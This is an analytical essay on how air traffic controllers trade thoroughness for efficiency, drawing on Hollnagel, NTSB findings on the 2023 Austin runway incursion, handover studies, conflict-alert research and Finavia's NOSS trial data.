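Radio calls take time that the controller could spend on conflict search, and only one person can usefully speak on the frequency at once. Hollnagel illustrates the trade-off with approach controllers at Frankfurt. The standard wording for greeting a Lufthansa arrival is "DLH123, Langen Radar identified, cleared OSMAX 25 Transition, high speed approved", which takes about 4.7 seconds. In practice, according to Hollnagel, the controller says "Gude, DLH123, OSMAX 25 Transition, high speed", which takes about 3.0 seconds.

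The OSMAX 25 Transition is a published arrival route, and "identified" means that the controller has matched the flight to its symbol on the screen. The shorter call omits "identified", the name of the control unit, and "cleared" and "approved", the two words that express permission. The controller adds "Gude", a friendly local greeting, so the call is not as short as it could be.

Hollnagel counts about 14 transmissions per arrival, leaving out the time for readbacks, and 50 arrivals an hour at peak times. That makes about 700 transmissions an hour. If controllers save one second on each, they save more than 11 minutes in every hour, which would explain why controllers in heavy traffic drift away from the standard wording.

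But the 11 minutes saved would be split among several controllers. At 4.7 seconds each, 700 calls take almost 55 minutes, not counting the pilots' replies. If readbacks take about as long, that makes 110 minutes of talk in an hour. Even at 3.0 seconds a call, the total would be 70 minutes. The calls can hardly fit on one frequency, so several controllers must divide them up. With three frequencies, each controller would save just under 4 minutes an hour, and the others couldn't directly use that time.

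Recordings from the United States suggest a similar scale. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix sampled five approach control facilities and found that an aircraft asked for service every 1 minute 26 seconds in the approach sectors, or about 42 an hour. From first contact until the controller passed the flight on, controller and pilot exchanged about 13 messages, using about 1 minute 16 seconds of airtime. If the controller sent half of those messages, saving a second on each would free six or seven seconds per aircraft, or 4 to 5 minutes an hour.

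In the American sample, the two averages together imply that an approach frequency is in use almost 90 per cent of the time. This estimate is rough, because the airtime figure also covers departures, and the same calculation for departure sectors gives more than an hour of talk per hour. On a frequency anywhere near that busy, four spare minutes could still determine whether a pilot gets an urgent message through.

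Hollnagel's example also depends on controllers being able to trim a second from every call. The long greeting to a new arrival has more words to spare than a short instruction to turn or descend. Prinzo and colleagues found that more than half of controllers' messages were already fairly short but rich in information. Dropping a word from one of those is more likely to remove something the pilot needs.

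The shortcut fails when the pilot doesn't understand the shortened call. A Lufthansa crew that lands at Frankfurt every week will know that "high speed" is permission to fly faster than usual. A crew on its first visit might wonder whether the controller was giving permission or commenting on their speed. If they ask and the extra exchange takes 10 seconds, it uses up the time saved on ten shortened calls. At that rate, shortening saves time overall only if fewer than one call in ten leads to such a query.

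A crew that asks what a call means reveals the problem, but if the crew guesses wrong instead, the controller's next chance to notice is the readback. Because the callsign shows which airline is calling, a controller can limit this risk by using the short form with regular visitors and the standard form with everyone else. That takes some attention, however, and the habit of using the short form tends to spread to crews it doesn't suit.

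Hollnagel contrasts the Frankfurt call with an official statement that clear, unambiguous wording will substantially reduce runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway. The contrast is a little unfair because the statement concerns movements on the ground, while the Frankfurt controllers are talking to aircraft in flight. Omitting "cleared" would be more worrying in a call to an aircraft waiting beside a runway.

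### Hearing a readback without comparing it

To check a readback fully, the controller has to remember the original instruction for a few seconds and compare every part of it, including the callsign, with the pilot's version. SKYbrary lists route clearances and clearances to enter, land on or take off from a runway among the items that pilots must always repeat. The usual shortcut is to accept a reply as correct if it comes in a plausible voice and is about the right length.

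Half-listening to a pilot's readback saves the controller's attention but, unlike shortening a call, saves no airtime, because the pilot speaks for just as long either way. If pilots do half the talking on the American approach frequencies, a controller there spends very roughly 25 minutes of a busy hour listening. A controller who only half listens can use some of that time to write on a strip or look at the next pair of aircraft. Colleagues could not easily notice this, and the controller might not either.

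Prinzo and colleagues report that pilots' full readbacks rose from 60 per cent in 1996 to more than 82 per cent in 2004. A full readback gives the controller a better chance to catch an error, but only if the controller compares it with the original instruction. It also takes longer to follow.

Suppose an aircraft is at FL 210 and the controller clears it to FL 130 because another aircraft is cruising beneath it at FL 120. The pilot reads back FL 110. If the controller doesn't correct the readback, everything looks normal until the aircraft reaches FL 130, which takes four minutes at 2,000 feet a minute. The mistake first appears on the screen when the aircraft continues below FL 130, and by then it has lost its 1,000 feet of vertical separation from the one below.

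SKYbrary also warns, in general terms, that an uncorrected readback error may stay hidden until the controller sees the aircraft deviate on the display. Some displays also show the level the crew has selected in the cockpit, which would give the controller an earlier chance to notice the error. Without that information, the error is easiest to catch during the few seconds of the readback. A missed conflict, by contrast, can become apparent gradually as two aircraft converge.

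A controller can also check the level in a readback but miss the callsign. If two flights on the frequency have similar callsigns, the wrong one may read back the right level. A controller listening only for "FL 130" would accept the readback, and the wrong aircraft would begin to descend while the intended one stayed at its level.

An early attempt to automate readback checks shows why the shortcut feels safe. The German Aerospace Center, DLR (2023), used 7.7 hours of air traffic speech from the United Kingdom and Iceland. It trained a program on 129,000 artificial exchanges between controllers and pilots, then tested it on 87 wrong readbacks and 2,200 correct ones. The program caught 37 of the errors and raised 133 false alarms, so nearly four in five alarms were false.

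DLR gives the program's accuracy as 92 per cent. A program that accepted every readback without listening would have been right 2,200 times out of 2,287, or 96 per cent of the time, and would have caught no errors. A controller who stops comparing readbacks will likewise be right nearly all the time. That success rate is almost no measure of the check's value, because the check only helps in the few cases where the pilot is wrong.

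Some of those few cases end badly. The Flight Safety Foundation (2001) summarised 256 FAA reports of errors and deviations in airport towers between January 1997 and June 1999, and miscommunication between controllers and pilots was a factor in 19 per cent of them. The reports are old and cover only occasions when something had already gone wrong. They also don't separate controllers who had stopped comparing from controllers who listened carefully and misheard.

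### Looking at the runway before giving it away

Before clearing an aircraft to take off or land, a tower controller has to establish that the runway is free and will stay free for long enough. In clear weather, this means looking along the whole runway, at the taxiways that lead onto it, and out along the final approach. Good practice is for controllers to compare what they see with the flight strips or other records, because a small vehicle at the far end is easy to overlook at night and a record may be out of date.

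A controller can shorten the runway scan by looking only where traffic normally is, or skip it and rely on remembering that the last aircraft has gone. If a full scan takes five seconds and the airport has 50 take-offs and landings an hour, scanning takes a little over four minutes an hour. A controller who skips most of it will rarely be wrong, because the runway is usually as they remember it, but they will be wrong when they have forgotten something. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary, tower controllers forgot aircraft on the runway and runway closures, among other things.

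In *How Thoroughly Do Proposed Nextgen Mid-Term Operational Improvements Address Existing Threats?*, Holbrook, Stasio and colleagues (2011) analysed 200 reports that tower controllers at large US airports had submitted to a voluntary scheme. They identified 225 incidents and traced 163 to the local position, which controls the runways. In one, a pilot landed on a runway that the controller had not assigned. The controller was distracted and learned of the landing from the crew of another aircraft in position to take off from the same runway.

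The researchers most often classified the causes as cognitive factors, which include losing track of the situation. That category covers both controllers who looked but missed the aircraft and those who didn't look. Holbrook and colleagues caution that the reports are voluntary and may not be representative, so the figures can't show how dangerous the runway position is compared with others.

Even a thorough scan is soon out of date. In another of the reports, a crew had just read back its take-off clearance when a second airliner, crossing the runway, stopped in the intersection and turned towards the first aircraft. The controller had to tell the second crew at least three times to keep going straight across. The controller caught the error by watching after giving the clearance, because an earlier scan could not have shown it.

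### The near-collision at Austin

In fog, a controller may not be able to see the runway well enough to scan it. At about 6:40 a.m. on 4 February 2023, a controller in Austin, Texas, cleared a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 to take off from the runway on which a FedEx Boeing 767 was about to land. It was dark, visibility was about a quarter of a mile, and the tower had no equipment to show aircraft on the ground. The two aircraft came within 150 to 170 feet of each other, less than the length of the 767. None of the 131 people on board the two aircraft was hurt.

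The times below come from *Runway Incursion and Overflight* (2024) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which reconstructed the event from radio recordings and position data. The hold-short line is the marking where an aircraft waits for permission to enter the runway.

| Time | Southwest aircraft | FedEx aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 6:38:47 | Crew reports "short of" the runway and ready; aircraft is 550 feet from the hold-short line | 4.4 miles from the runway |
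| 6:38:58 | Controller clears it for take-off | 3.9 miles |
| 6:39:26 | Reaches the hold-short line | 2.8 miles |
| 6:39:44 | Has just entered the runway | 2 miles |
| 6:39:55 | Stops on the runway to run up its engines | About 1.5 miles |
| 6:40:10 | Crew reports "rollin' now"; aircraft is still at the start of the runway | 0.8 miles |
| 6:40:29 | Accelerating, about 1,000 feet along | Just over the runway; crew abandons the landing |

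FAA rules required the controller to determine an aircraft's position before clearing it for take-off. Controllers who cannot see an aircraft or find it on a display may ask the pilot to report its position. Asking "say your position" and hearing the answer would have taken perhaps five seconds, but the controller did not ask. He assumed that the Southwest aircraft was already at the line, because in his experience Southwest was the "most ready carrier" at Austin and its crews were in place when they called.

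His expectation was partly right. The NTSB measured how long nine earlier departures that morning took from clearance to the start of the take-off run, and the two Southwest flights were the quickest, at 49 and 59 seconds. But he was wrong about where aircraft were when they called. Of the nine for which the NTSB had positions, only two were at the line. The other seven, including both Southwest flights, were between 200 and 1,000 feet short of it.

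The same assumption had probably been false for most of the morning, but this went unnoticed because no aircraft was coming in to land behind those departures, so an extra minute on the taxiway made no difference. Because the FedEx flight was the first arrival of the day, all the controller's evidence that his way of working was safe came from cases in which it could hardly have failed.

The controller needed to compare the time available with the time that departures were taking, as well as ask for the aircraft's position. Under the separation rule, the Southwest aircraft had to begin its take-off run while the FedEx aircraft was still at least 2 miles from the runway. FedEx reached that point 46 seconds after the controller began the clearance. Even the quickest earlier departure had taken 49 seconds, and the two aircraft that were actually at the line had taken 82 and 89. Those crews had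 no traffic behind them and perhaps no reason to hurry. Still, judging by that morning's departures, the plan would have been very tight even if the controller's assumption had been correct.

The Southwest crew made things worse by stopping for 19 seconds to run up the engines, which their airline's procedures called for in freezing fog. They weren't required to tell the controller, though the NTSB thinks it would have been prudent. But the FedEx plane was already within about 1.5 miles when they stopped, so the two planes had lost the required separation before the engine run began.

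After giving the clearance, the controller had less and less chance of finding out that he was wrong. He listened for the sound of a take-off and heard none. When he asked whether the Southwest aircraft was "on the roll", the answer could have meant that it was just starting to move or already well down the runway, and he didn't ask which. He later told investigators that he had hesitated to send FedEx around inside 2 miles because the Southwest aircraft might have been lifting off at that moment. If he had known where it was, he could have chosen which clearance to cancel, but without knowing, he thought either choice looked dangerous.

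The controller took this shortcut in light traffic. He said there was "no pressure to expedite" the departure and that he definitely could have held it. Hollnagel's point that there are too many checks and too few seconds therefore doesn't explain why he skipped this one. The ETTO rule "it normally works" fits better. The NTSB attributes the assumption to expectation bias, in which a person responds to what they expect instead of what is happening.

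The case is also unusually good evidence of a habit, because the NTSB had recordings of the earlier departures and found no sign that the controller had asked any of those crews to verify their position. He believed that he and his supervisor had told crews to report when they were holding at the line, but the recordings did not support this.

The controller was only partly to blame for the habit. He had not worked in such low visibility during the previous year, and the tower had given no refresher training on it for at least two years. The NTSB listed the lack of training and the FAA's failure to require ground-detection equipment at Austin among the causes.

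Four days later the tower's manager sent staff a memorandum reminding them that departures take longer to get going in fog. It also reminded them that if a departing aircraft has not begun its take-off run by the time an arrival is 2 miles out, they must send the arrival around, cancel the take-off clearance, or do both. This gives controllers a definite point at which to act instead of continuing to expect the aircraft to take off. In fog, without ground-detection equipment, they still have to ask the pilot whether the aircraft is moving.

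## Checks left to colleagues, pilots and alarms

A controller may skip a check because someone else has made it or is about to. Two of Hollnagel's ETTO rules cover this: "It has been checked earlier by someone else" and "It will be checked later by someone else". Relying on others can be sensible. A planner and an executive share a sector so that neither has to do everything, and a pilot can see things that a controller cannot. But it fails if the others can't see what the controller would have checked, or don't realise that nobody else is checking it. Two people can also skip the same check because each is sure that the other has made it.

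### Relying on the planner's search

In the earlier example, the planner advised the executive to stop IVB995's first climb at FL 340, below DJK0905. An executive who issues that clearance without searching again for conflicts saves time and has some reason to trust the plan. The planner searched before the flight arrived, and SKYbrary lists following the planner's plan among the executive's duties. But the same list also includes keeping the aircraft apart. Two people are therefore supposed to look for conflicts, and only one does if the executive relies on the planner's search.

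Suppose the executive has meanwhile turned a third aircraft, cruising at FL 340, around a storm and into the path of IVB995. The planner was on the telephone and didn't hear the instruction. The plan, which was correct ten minutes ago, is now dangerous. The planner expects the executive to compare the two aircraft before clearing the climb, while the executive thinks the planner already has.

The planner might notice the turn on the screen, but some windows and some fields in an aircraft's label may be available to only one of the two controllers. The planner also can't tell from the clearance whether the executive searched, because the words are the same either way. If neither controller looks again, the mistake shows up when the aircraft visibly converge.

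Controllers call watching each other's work the four-eye principle. SKYbrary's *Cross-Checking Process* describes planners listening to the radio, as far as they can, for lapses and wrong readbacks, but adds that controllers rarely have the capacity to monitor their colleagues. Airline crews have a firmer arrangement, in which one pilot flies, the other has a duty to monitor, and the airline's procedures should list actions that the second pilot must cross-check. An executive controller has no comparable assurance that the planner was listening to any particular call.

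EUROCONTROL's *Operational Safety Study* (2015) used 22 actual events to examine how controllers miss conflicts involving a neighbouring sector. One of the four most frequent contributing factors was a wrong or insufficient plan that nobody corrected. In one event, the controller of a low sector arranged a fast climb with the high sector but forgot the sector in between. The high sector's approval served as a check only on its own airspace.

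In another event, two controllers agreed that something would happen "after the A320". One thought nothing would happen until the aircraft had passed the A320. The other took the phrase to mean "subject to the A320", which left him some flexibility. Both could reasonably believe they had settled the matter. The study can't show how often colleagues correct a bad plan, since a corrected plan seldom leads to an incident.

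*Loss of Separation* states that two controllers handling the same traffic are more likely to detect errors than one. The second controller helps less if both tend to miss the same errors. A planner and an executive look at much the same data and often share habits. If both have seen a daily flight pass safely a hundred times, both may ignore it on the day it is late.

Researchers had little evidence on this for a long time. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) observed that the American authorities had generally treated controlling as an individual job. It described research on teamwork in air traffic control as relatively sparse, so it drew on studies of cockpit crews. Those studies are a doubtful guide to how much a planner adds, because planners monitor only out of habit, while pilots do it as part of their job.

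### Taking over a position in 25 seconds

The vast majority of handovers take place without any problems, according to a EUROCONTROL message quoted in SKYbrary's *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions*. *Study Report on Factors Affecting Handovers* (Fassert and Bezzina, 2007) summarises a study by NATS, the British air traffic company, which had found a disproportionate number of errors at the beginning of shifts. When NATS researchers studied handovers at the London control centre in 1999, they found that the average one lasted 25 seconds. In a sector with 12 aircraft, that allows about two seconds for each, even if the controllers discuss nothing else. Controllers had no formal training in the procedure and did not always pass on what their manual required.

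The outgoing controller can often keep the briefing short safely by leaving out callsigns, levels and routes, which the incoming controller can read from the screen. But the screen doesn't show what the outgoing controller was about to do. Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough (2008), in *En Route Operational Errors*, give the example of an aircraft that needs to turn some time in the next ten minutes. If the outgoing controller forgets to mention the turn, the incoming controller sees an aircraft flying normally along its route and has no reason to ask about it.

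Sometimes the newcomer does see the problem. Fassert and Bezzina describe a French incident in which a controller took over from an old friend, noticed a conflict, and thought that his friend "must have taken appropriate actions". He didn't ask. His friend could have answered in a few seconds, but the two were used to understanding each other without spelling things out. Fassert and Bezzina also report that some controllers think it rude to give a colleague too much information or ask too many questions. This fits Hollnagel's rule "If you don't say anything, I won't either".

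In a Portuguese case, the outgoing controller had only two aircraft, and the incoming controller was his former trainee. They chatted about football, and the incoming controller asked no questions. As at Austin, lack of time doesn't explain the shortcut. One aircraft turned to avoid bad weather, and the other never reached the level the outgoing controller had cleared it to. Seconds after taking over, the incoming controller found that the two had lost separation, and he resolved it with an emergency instruction.

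A newcomer also needs time to absorb a good briefing. Controllers in the NATS study thought they needed about two minutes to build a full picture of the traffic, but video recordings showed that most senior controllers took more than three minutes on average. SKYbrary advises the outgoing controller to stay for a few minutes, but Bailey and colleagues report that in the United States this overlap usually lasts less than 30 seconds. If British and American controllers are alike, the person who knows the plan often leaves well before the newcomer has understood the traffic. The newcomer knows who is responsible for the sector but may not know which problems the previous controller left unsolved.

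NATS then tried a checklist called PRAWNS, which stands for pressure, runways, airports or adjacent sectors, weather, non-standard information, and strips. In a four-month trial that began in October 2000, the average briefing grew from 25 to 45 seconds. Incoming controllers asked more questions, and their colleagues handed over fewer incomplete plans. Serious incidents linked to handovers also fell, but the trial was too short for NATS to be confident about that. A controller who takes over a position six times in a shift would spend only two extra minutes on briefings.

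Controllers sometimes hand over a position without using the checklist. In a Canadian incident, a controller asked for an immediate break and briefed his replacement without mentioning that two aircraft were in conflict. Neither controller looked at the checklist at the position. Canadian investigators had heard in other cases that controllers seldom if ever used such lists during briefings. No written rule required controllers to use the checklist until the unit introduced one after the incident.

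The largest set of figures comes from Bailey and colleagues, who analysed 1,965 cases between 2001 and 2004 in which American en-route controllers had let aircraft come too close. Investigators had marked the relief briefing as a cause in 455 of them, or 23 per cent. Of these 455 errors, 95 happened in the controller's first ten minutes at the position and 69 in the next ten.

Every turn at a position has a first ten minutes, while only some turns last an hour, so more errors would occur soon after a handover even if the risk never changed. For this alone to explain the drop from 95 to 69, more than a quarter of turns would have to end very early, which seems unlikely. Bailey and colleagues had no data on how long controllers normally stayed, so they could not determine whether the minutes after a handover are especially dangerous.

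Investigators may also have blamed briefings too readily. They attributed 15 of the 455 errors to the briefing even though the controller had been at work for more than an hour and a half. Controllers who advised the researchers said investigators often recorded any departure from procedure. For example, they might note an unused checklist when the real cause was a misheard readback.

Only 37 of the 455 cases included any detail about what was wrong with the briefing. For cases in the first ten minutes, investigators noted nine times that the incoming controller had not used information from the briefing, and five times that the briefing was incomplete. For the next ten minutes, the counts were two and four. The counts are too small to show a pattern, but they show that a complete briefing can still fail. Briefings are recorded, so an investigator can hear whether the outgoing controller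 mentioned an aircraft, but not whether the incoming controller understood why it mattered.

Handovers are harder when a supervisor splits a busy sector. They can also be harder when a planner and an executive swap seats, because the two may hardly brief each other when each assumes that the other already knows the traffic. If both leave at once, nobody who remembers the plan remains, so *Hand-over/take-over of operational positions* advises against relieving both together.

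### Giving the job to a pilot

Visual separation means keeping two aircraft apart by sight instead of by a fixed distance on radar. Sometimes a tower controller who can see both aircraft does this, but often a pilot does. When a pilot does it under American rules, the controller first tells the pilot where the other aircraft is, which way it is going and usually what type it is. The pilot must report having it in sight before the controller gives the instruction to maintain visual separation. The pilot accepts responsibility by acknowledging that instruction, and must then keep the other aircraft in view, stay clear of it, and tell the controller promptly on losing sight of it. If the two are converging, the controller must also tell the other crew that visual separation is in use.

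The procedure saves a lot of space. Suppose aircraft are landing 4 miles apart and a small aircraft wants to cross their path at the same height. Staying 3 miles from each of them, a common radar minimum near airports, would require a gap of at least 6 miles. The controller would have to make the small aircraft wait or delay the next arrival by at least 2 miles, or about 51 seconds at 140 knots. If the crossing pilot can see the arrivals, the small aircraft can pass behind one and well ahead of the next, and nobody has to slow down. Airports with closely spaced parallel runways gain even more, because pilots who can see each other may land almost side by side. San Francisco has traditionally landed only around half as many aircraft when low cloud prevented this.

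Visual separation replaces one approved check with another, so a controller who uses it as the rules intend is not taking a shortcut. It becomes a shortcut when the controller accepts "traffic in sight" without considering which aircraft the pilot has seen, or stops watching the two aircraft afterwards.

A pilot who accepts visual separation knows that they are responsible for keeping clear of the other aircraft. But the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, especially at night, when several sets of landing lights are lined up on the approach. The pilot will sound just as confident either way. The controller can see both aircraft on radar but not what the pilot is looking at. This was the case before the collision near Washington in January 2025, when a helicopter crew had accepted visual separation from an airliner.

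Even a pilot looking in the right direction may have trouble seeing another aircraft on a collision course. When two aircraft are on a steady collision course, each stays in the same place in the other's windscreen, so there is almost no movement to catch the eye. The other aircraft also looks small until very late. If it is 100 feet across and the two are closing at 300 knots, or a mile every 12 seconds, then one minute before impact it is 5 miles away and covers about a fifth of a degree. Twelve seconds before impact it still covers less than one degree, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.

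American guidance for pilots allows about 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger, decide what to do and get their own aircraft to respond. In one example, a pilot who first notices the other aircraft when it looks as wide as a finger has probably noticed it too late. Visual separation is safer than relying on pilots to spot each other unaided, because the controller has told the pilot where to look. But the pilot also has to fly, and may lose sight of the other aircraft behind part of the cockpit or against city lights.

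When a pilot is responsible for visual separation, the controller may not recognise a failure until very late. If two aircraft should be 3 miles apart, the controller can see on radar that 2 miles is too close. But aircraft under visual separation may properly pass much closer than that, so two that are heading for a collision can look the same as two that a pilot is keeping safely apart.

In some airspace, controllers separate flights on instruments from each other but not from aircraft flying by sight, which they leave the pilots to watch for. SKYbrary warns that crews flying on instruments may wrongly assume that controllers are keeping them apart from those aircraft too.

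### Waiting for the alarm

A short-term conflict alert projects aircraft paths forward, typically by up to about two minutes, and warns the controller if two aircraft seem about to come too close. It gives the same warning whether or not the controller has already searched for conflicts. If the controller hasn't, the alert is the first check and leaves little time to act.

These alarms can be wrong because they use limited information. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute and is cleared to stop at FL 350, below another at FL 360. As it passes FL 340, it is 20 seconds from levelling off. A program that uses only the aircraft's height and rate of climb will predict that it reaches FL 360 in 40 seconds, and may sound an alarm even though both pilots are doing what they should.

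False alarms could teach controllers to ignore real ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for this effect in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), using radar data surrounding 495 alerts from American en-route centres, 45 per cent of which they classed as false. Centres with more false alerts had more cases in which controllers did not respond, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers were ignoring true alerts or responding more slowly. Their conference paper on nearly the same data, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), adds that the alerts came from five facilities, and that those with more false alerts did not have more losses of separation. A comparison of five facilities could easily miss a modest effect, but it should have shown a large one.

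Wickens and colleagues also found that controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alarm sounded, so they were checking for many conflicts themselves. They relied on the alarm more when the conflict between a pair of aircraft was hard to visualise. In this field, relying on an alarm usually means taking its silence as a sign of safety. Yet controllers were also less inclined to act when the alarm sounded for these pairs. This is a concern because a controller who has trouble picturing a conflict is also badly placed to judge whether the alarm is right. The researchers saw no need to substantially change how the system calculates alerts, but suggested improving how it handles these difficult pairs.

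Other researchers recommended broader changes. In *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) proposed changing both the calculations and the way alerts appear to controllers. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62 per cent of en-route conflict alerts were nuisances, based partly on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. An alert about a real conflict may still be a nuisance if the controller has already dealt with it, which could explain part of the difference from the 45 per cent that Wickens and colleagues called false. The two groups also worried about different effects of alarms, which can distract a controller without making that controller ignore the next one.

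The reassuring American result may not hold where nearly every alarm is false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in the upper airspace of part of West Africa. Experts judged 313 of them to be false. In the American data, slightly more than half of the alerts were true, so it made sense to check each one. As with readbacks, a controller in the West African airspace who stopped checking would nearly always be right, and might work for years before discovering the risk.

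Rules can't easily settle when a controller should overrule an alarm. Holbrook and colleagues point out that American tower controllers are instructed to obey automated runway warnings regardless of what they can see. Some faced a warning that was obviously false and had to choose between following it and doing what they thought safer. In one case the controller did not send an aircraft around. If controllers may overrule an alarm whenever they feel sure, the alarm won't help when they are sure but wrong. However, obeying every false alarm would mean breaking off safe landings.

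If both controllers in a sector treat a silent alarm as proof that the traffic is safe, the planner may add little protection against a conflict that the alarm misses. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared people working alone with two-person crews in a simulated flying task. An automated aid flagged most of the events that needed a response but missed some. The crews were just as likely as the individuals to overlook the events that the aid missed. The task was not air traffic control, and an experienced planner and executive might do better.

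## How often shortcuts succeed

After a near-collision, NTSB investigators reviewed the recordings and learned that the Austin controller had taken the same shortcut all morning. Nobody has a reason to review the recordings of an ordinary morning, so shortcuts that work usually go unnoticed. To find out how often they work, someone has to observe controllers before anyone knows how the shift will end.

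Air traffic organisations study everyday work with the Normal Operations Safety Survey (NOSS), in which controllers sit behind a colleague during a normal shift and write down what happens. The International Civil Aviation Organization set up a group to develop the method after airlines had used a similar survey of pilots. *Normal operations safety survey*, a dissertation on the method, describes its aim as capturing how air traffic control actually operates rather than how its designers intended, which is close to the idea of work-as-done.

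### What the observers write down

NOSS observers record threats, errors and undesired states. A threat is an event or another person's error that the controller cannot influence but has to deal with, such as a wrong readback from a pilot. An error is an action or omission by the observed controller that departs from what the controller or the organisation intended or expected. An undesired state is an unintended traffic situation that reduces the safety margin without being a reportable incident. Errors that lead to another error or an undesired state count as mismanaged.

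In an example from Helsinki in *Finavia NOSS Trial Report* (Patterson, 2007), a controller slowed flight FIN482 to 210 knots, but the aircraft ahead was much slower, so the observer recorded an error. FIN482 was soon 4 miles behind it and 100 knots faster, which counted as an undesired state. At that rate the gap would have shrunk to the 3-mile minimum in 36 seconds. The controller told the crew to slow to their final approach speed, and the tower controller confirmed that he could see both aircraft, so the 3-mile minimum no longer applied. The error counted as mismanaged, but nothing reportable happened.

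The observers in this trial had two days of classroom training, then practised and received feedback. Managers promised not to use the results for discipline, and controllers could refuse to take part. Afterwards a separate team read every report, looked for events the observer had missed, and compared the rest with the written procedures.

### The Finavia trial

Finavia, which then ran air traffic control in Finland, held the trial, the first in Europe, in August 2006. Six observers watched 63 sessions, 41 at the area control centre in Tampere, 13 in the Helsinki tower and 9 in Helsinki approach control. They watched for 54 hours and 25 minutes in all and saw at least one error in 55 sessions, or 87 per cent.

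The observers saw 184 errors and found a suitable code for 176, or about one every 19 minutes. Nine of those, or 5 per cent, were mismanaged.

| Kind of error | Errors coded | Mismanaged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct procedure not used | 27 | 4 |
| Off-task conversation that distracts the controller | 25 | 2 |
| Incomplete briefing or coordination | 17 | 1 |
| Wrong taxi instruction | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong speed instruction | 1 | 1 |
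| All other kinds | 104 | 0 |

Of these errors, failing to use the correct procedure is the closest to a shortcut. It led to further trouble in 15 per cent of cases, against 3 per cent for all other errors. Only nine errors were mismanaged, so this is at most a hint that shortcuts fail more often than other errors. Patterson warns that the trial was about a third of the size of a full survey. Even if the errors were independent, the true share that controllers mismanaged could be between about 3 and 9 per cent.

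The observers also recorded 26 undesired states, about one every two hours. Only one led to another error, when a controller failed to check for a conflict, and none became a reportable incident. The observers traced just four of the 26 to an error by the controller they were watching. In one of the other cases, a Russian military aircraft flew through controlled airspace without contacting the centre. In another, the runway layout at Helsinki forced 25 aircraft to cross a runway in a single session, 13 of them in front of an aircraft less than a minute from landing. Controllers who never took a shortcut would still have faced most of these situations.

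The trial also gives a rough count of how often controllers miss a wrong readback. The observers noticed 18 readback errors by pilots and recorded that a controller had missed one of them. That suggests controllers caught 17 out of 18, but the observers could not have recorded an error that they also misheard. In approach control the observers noticed four readback errors, roughly one every two hours. American researchers who analysed tapes of approach frequencies found about one every half-hour, according to *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature* (Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues, 2006), a report for the FAA. Pilots at Helsinki may have made fewer mistakes, or the observers may have missed some.

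Later surveys are much larger. Flight Safety Australia's *Communication threats and errors for air traffic control* reports an international total of about 4,500 observations in at least nine countries. Airservices, Australia's air traffic organisation, ran five rounds between 2012 and 2017. The most common error among its en-route and tower controllers was not using required checklists. Among controllers handling traffic around airports, it was using non-standard phrases, as in Hollnagel's example from Frankfurt. Very few of the errors led to another error or an undesired state. The article gives no percentages, so it supports the general pattern from Finland but not the 5 per cent figure.

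### What the Finavia figures leave out

Patterson concludes from the mismanaged errors that the system successfully managed the other 95 per cent. This is generous, because the report lists nobody as having noticed 109 of 174 errors. Controllers may have noticed some of these and ignored them as unimportant, or the observer may have missed the moment when someone noticed. But if nobody noticed an error and nothing came of it, then nobody managed it, and it was harmless for some other reason, perhaps because no other aircraft was nearby.

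Of 130 errors by executive controllers, planners noticed only 10. The executives noticed 29 themselves, and automated systems detected two. Planners may have been unable to see some of the remaining errors, and may have noticed others without saying so. Still, an executive who relies on the planner to catch mistakes probably won't hear about most of them.

It is also hard to tell how many of the errors were shortcuts. Entering the wrong number into a computer is a slip, but a controller who doesn't open a required checklist may have forgotten it or decided to do without it. Observers coded 10 failures to use a checklist or reference document, or to check equipment. Adding the 27 cases in which controllers did not use the correct procedure gives 37 possible shortcuts, about a fifth of all coded errors. Some of these were probably slips, and the other codes probably include some shortcuts.

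Many shortcuts would not appear in the count. NOSS does not record what controllers are thinking, so an observer cannot tell whether a controller who glances at two aircraft has compared them or merely looked at them. The observers recorded only three failures to check for a conflict in the whole trial, but controllers probably did not measure all the other pairs that good practice required.

The written definition of an error included departures from accepted good practice as well as from procedures. But observers said afterwards that they sometimes saw controllers depart from best practice and could not code this as an error when it broke no published procedure. Observers were therefore less likely to record a shortcut where the organisation left more to the controller's judgement. Controllers may also have been more careful than usual because an observer was sitting behind them, although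 they still had 25 distracting conversations.

Comparisons between units are doubtful too. The area control centre accounted for 65 per cent of the sessions but 85 per cent of the errors. Different people observed the centre and the tower, so the gap may be partly due to differences in what they counted as an error.

NOSS observers also stop recording if a reportable incident occurs, because the operation is no longer normal. This did not affect the Finavia trial, which had no such incidents, but in a survey of thousands of sessions it could exclude the cases in which a shortcut failed badly.

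Calculating how often a shortcut fails also requires knowing how often controllers take it. The observers found 13 incomplete briefings or similar coordination failures when controllers took over, opened or closed a position, but the failure rate can't be calculated without the total number of briefings.

### Whether controllers take shortcuts only when they are busy

Hollnagel's argument is strongest for controllers who have more to check than they have time for. If lack of time were the main reason controllers take shortcuts, they should take them often in heavy traffic and rarely in light traffic.

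At Finavia, the most common en-route error was off-task conversation, which made up 25 of the 150 errors at the area control centre. Such talk takes attention away from checking, though it isn't itself a shortcut because it doesn't replace a check. Controllers presumably chat more when they have time to spare, and Patterson notes that a conversation might technically be an error but cause no trouble at the current workload. The published figures don't show how busy the controllers were when they talked, so they only suggest that attention can lapse without pressure.

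American records cover many more cases but describe only failures. The FAA calls a loss of required separation an operational error when it results from something within air traffic control. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed more than 150 documents on these errors, published between 1960 and 2005. One document, from 1977, reported more errors in light and moderate traffic than in heavy traffic. From 1965 to 1980, the share of errors in light traffic gradually rose and the share in heavy traffic fell. But investigators rated the traffic by their own judgement, and "heavy" may have meant different things at different facilities.

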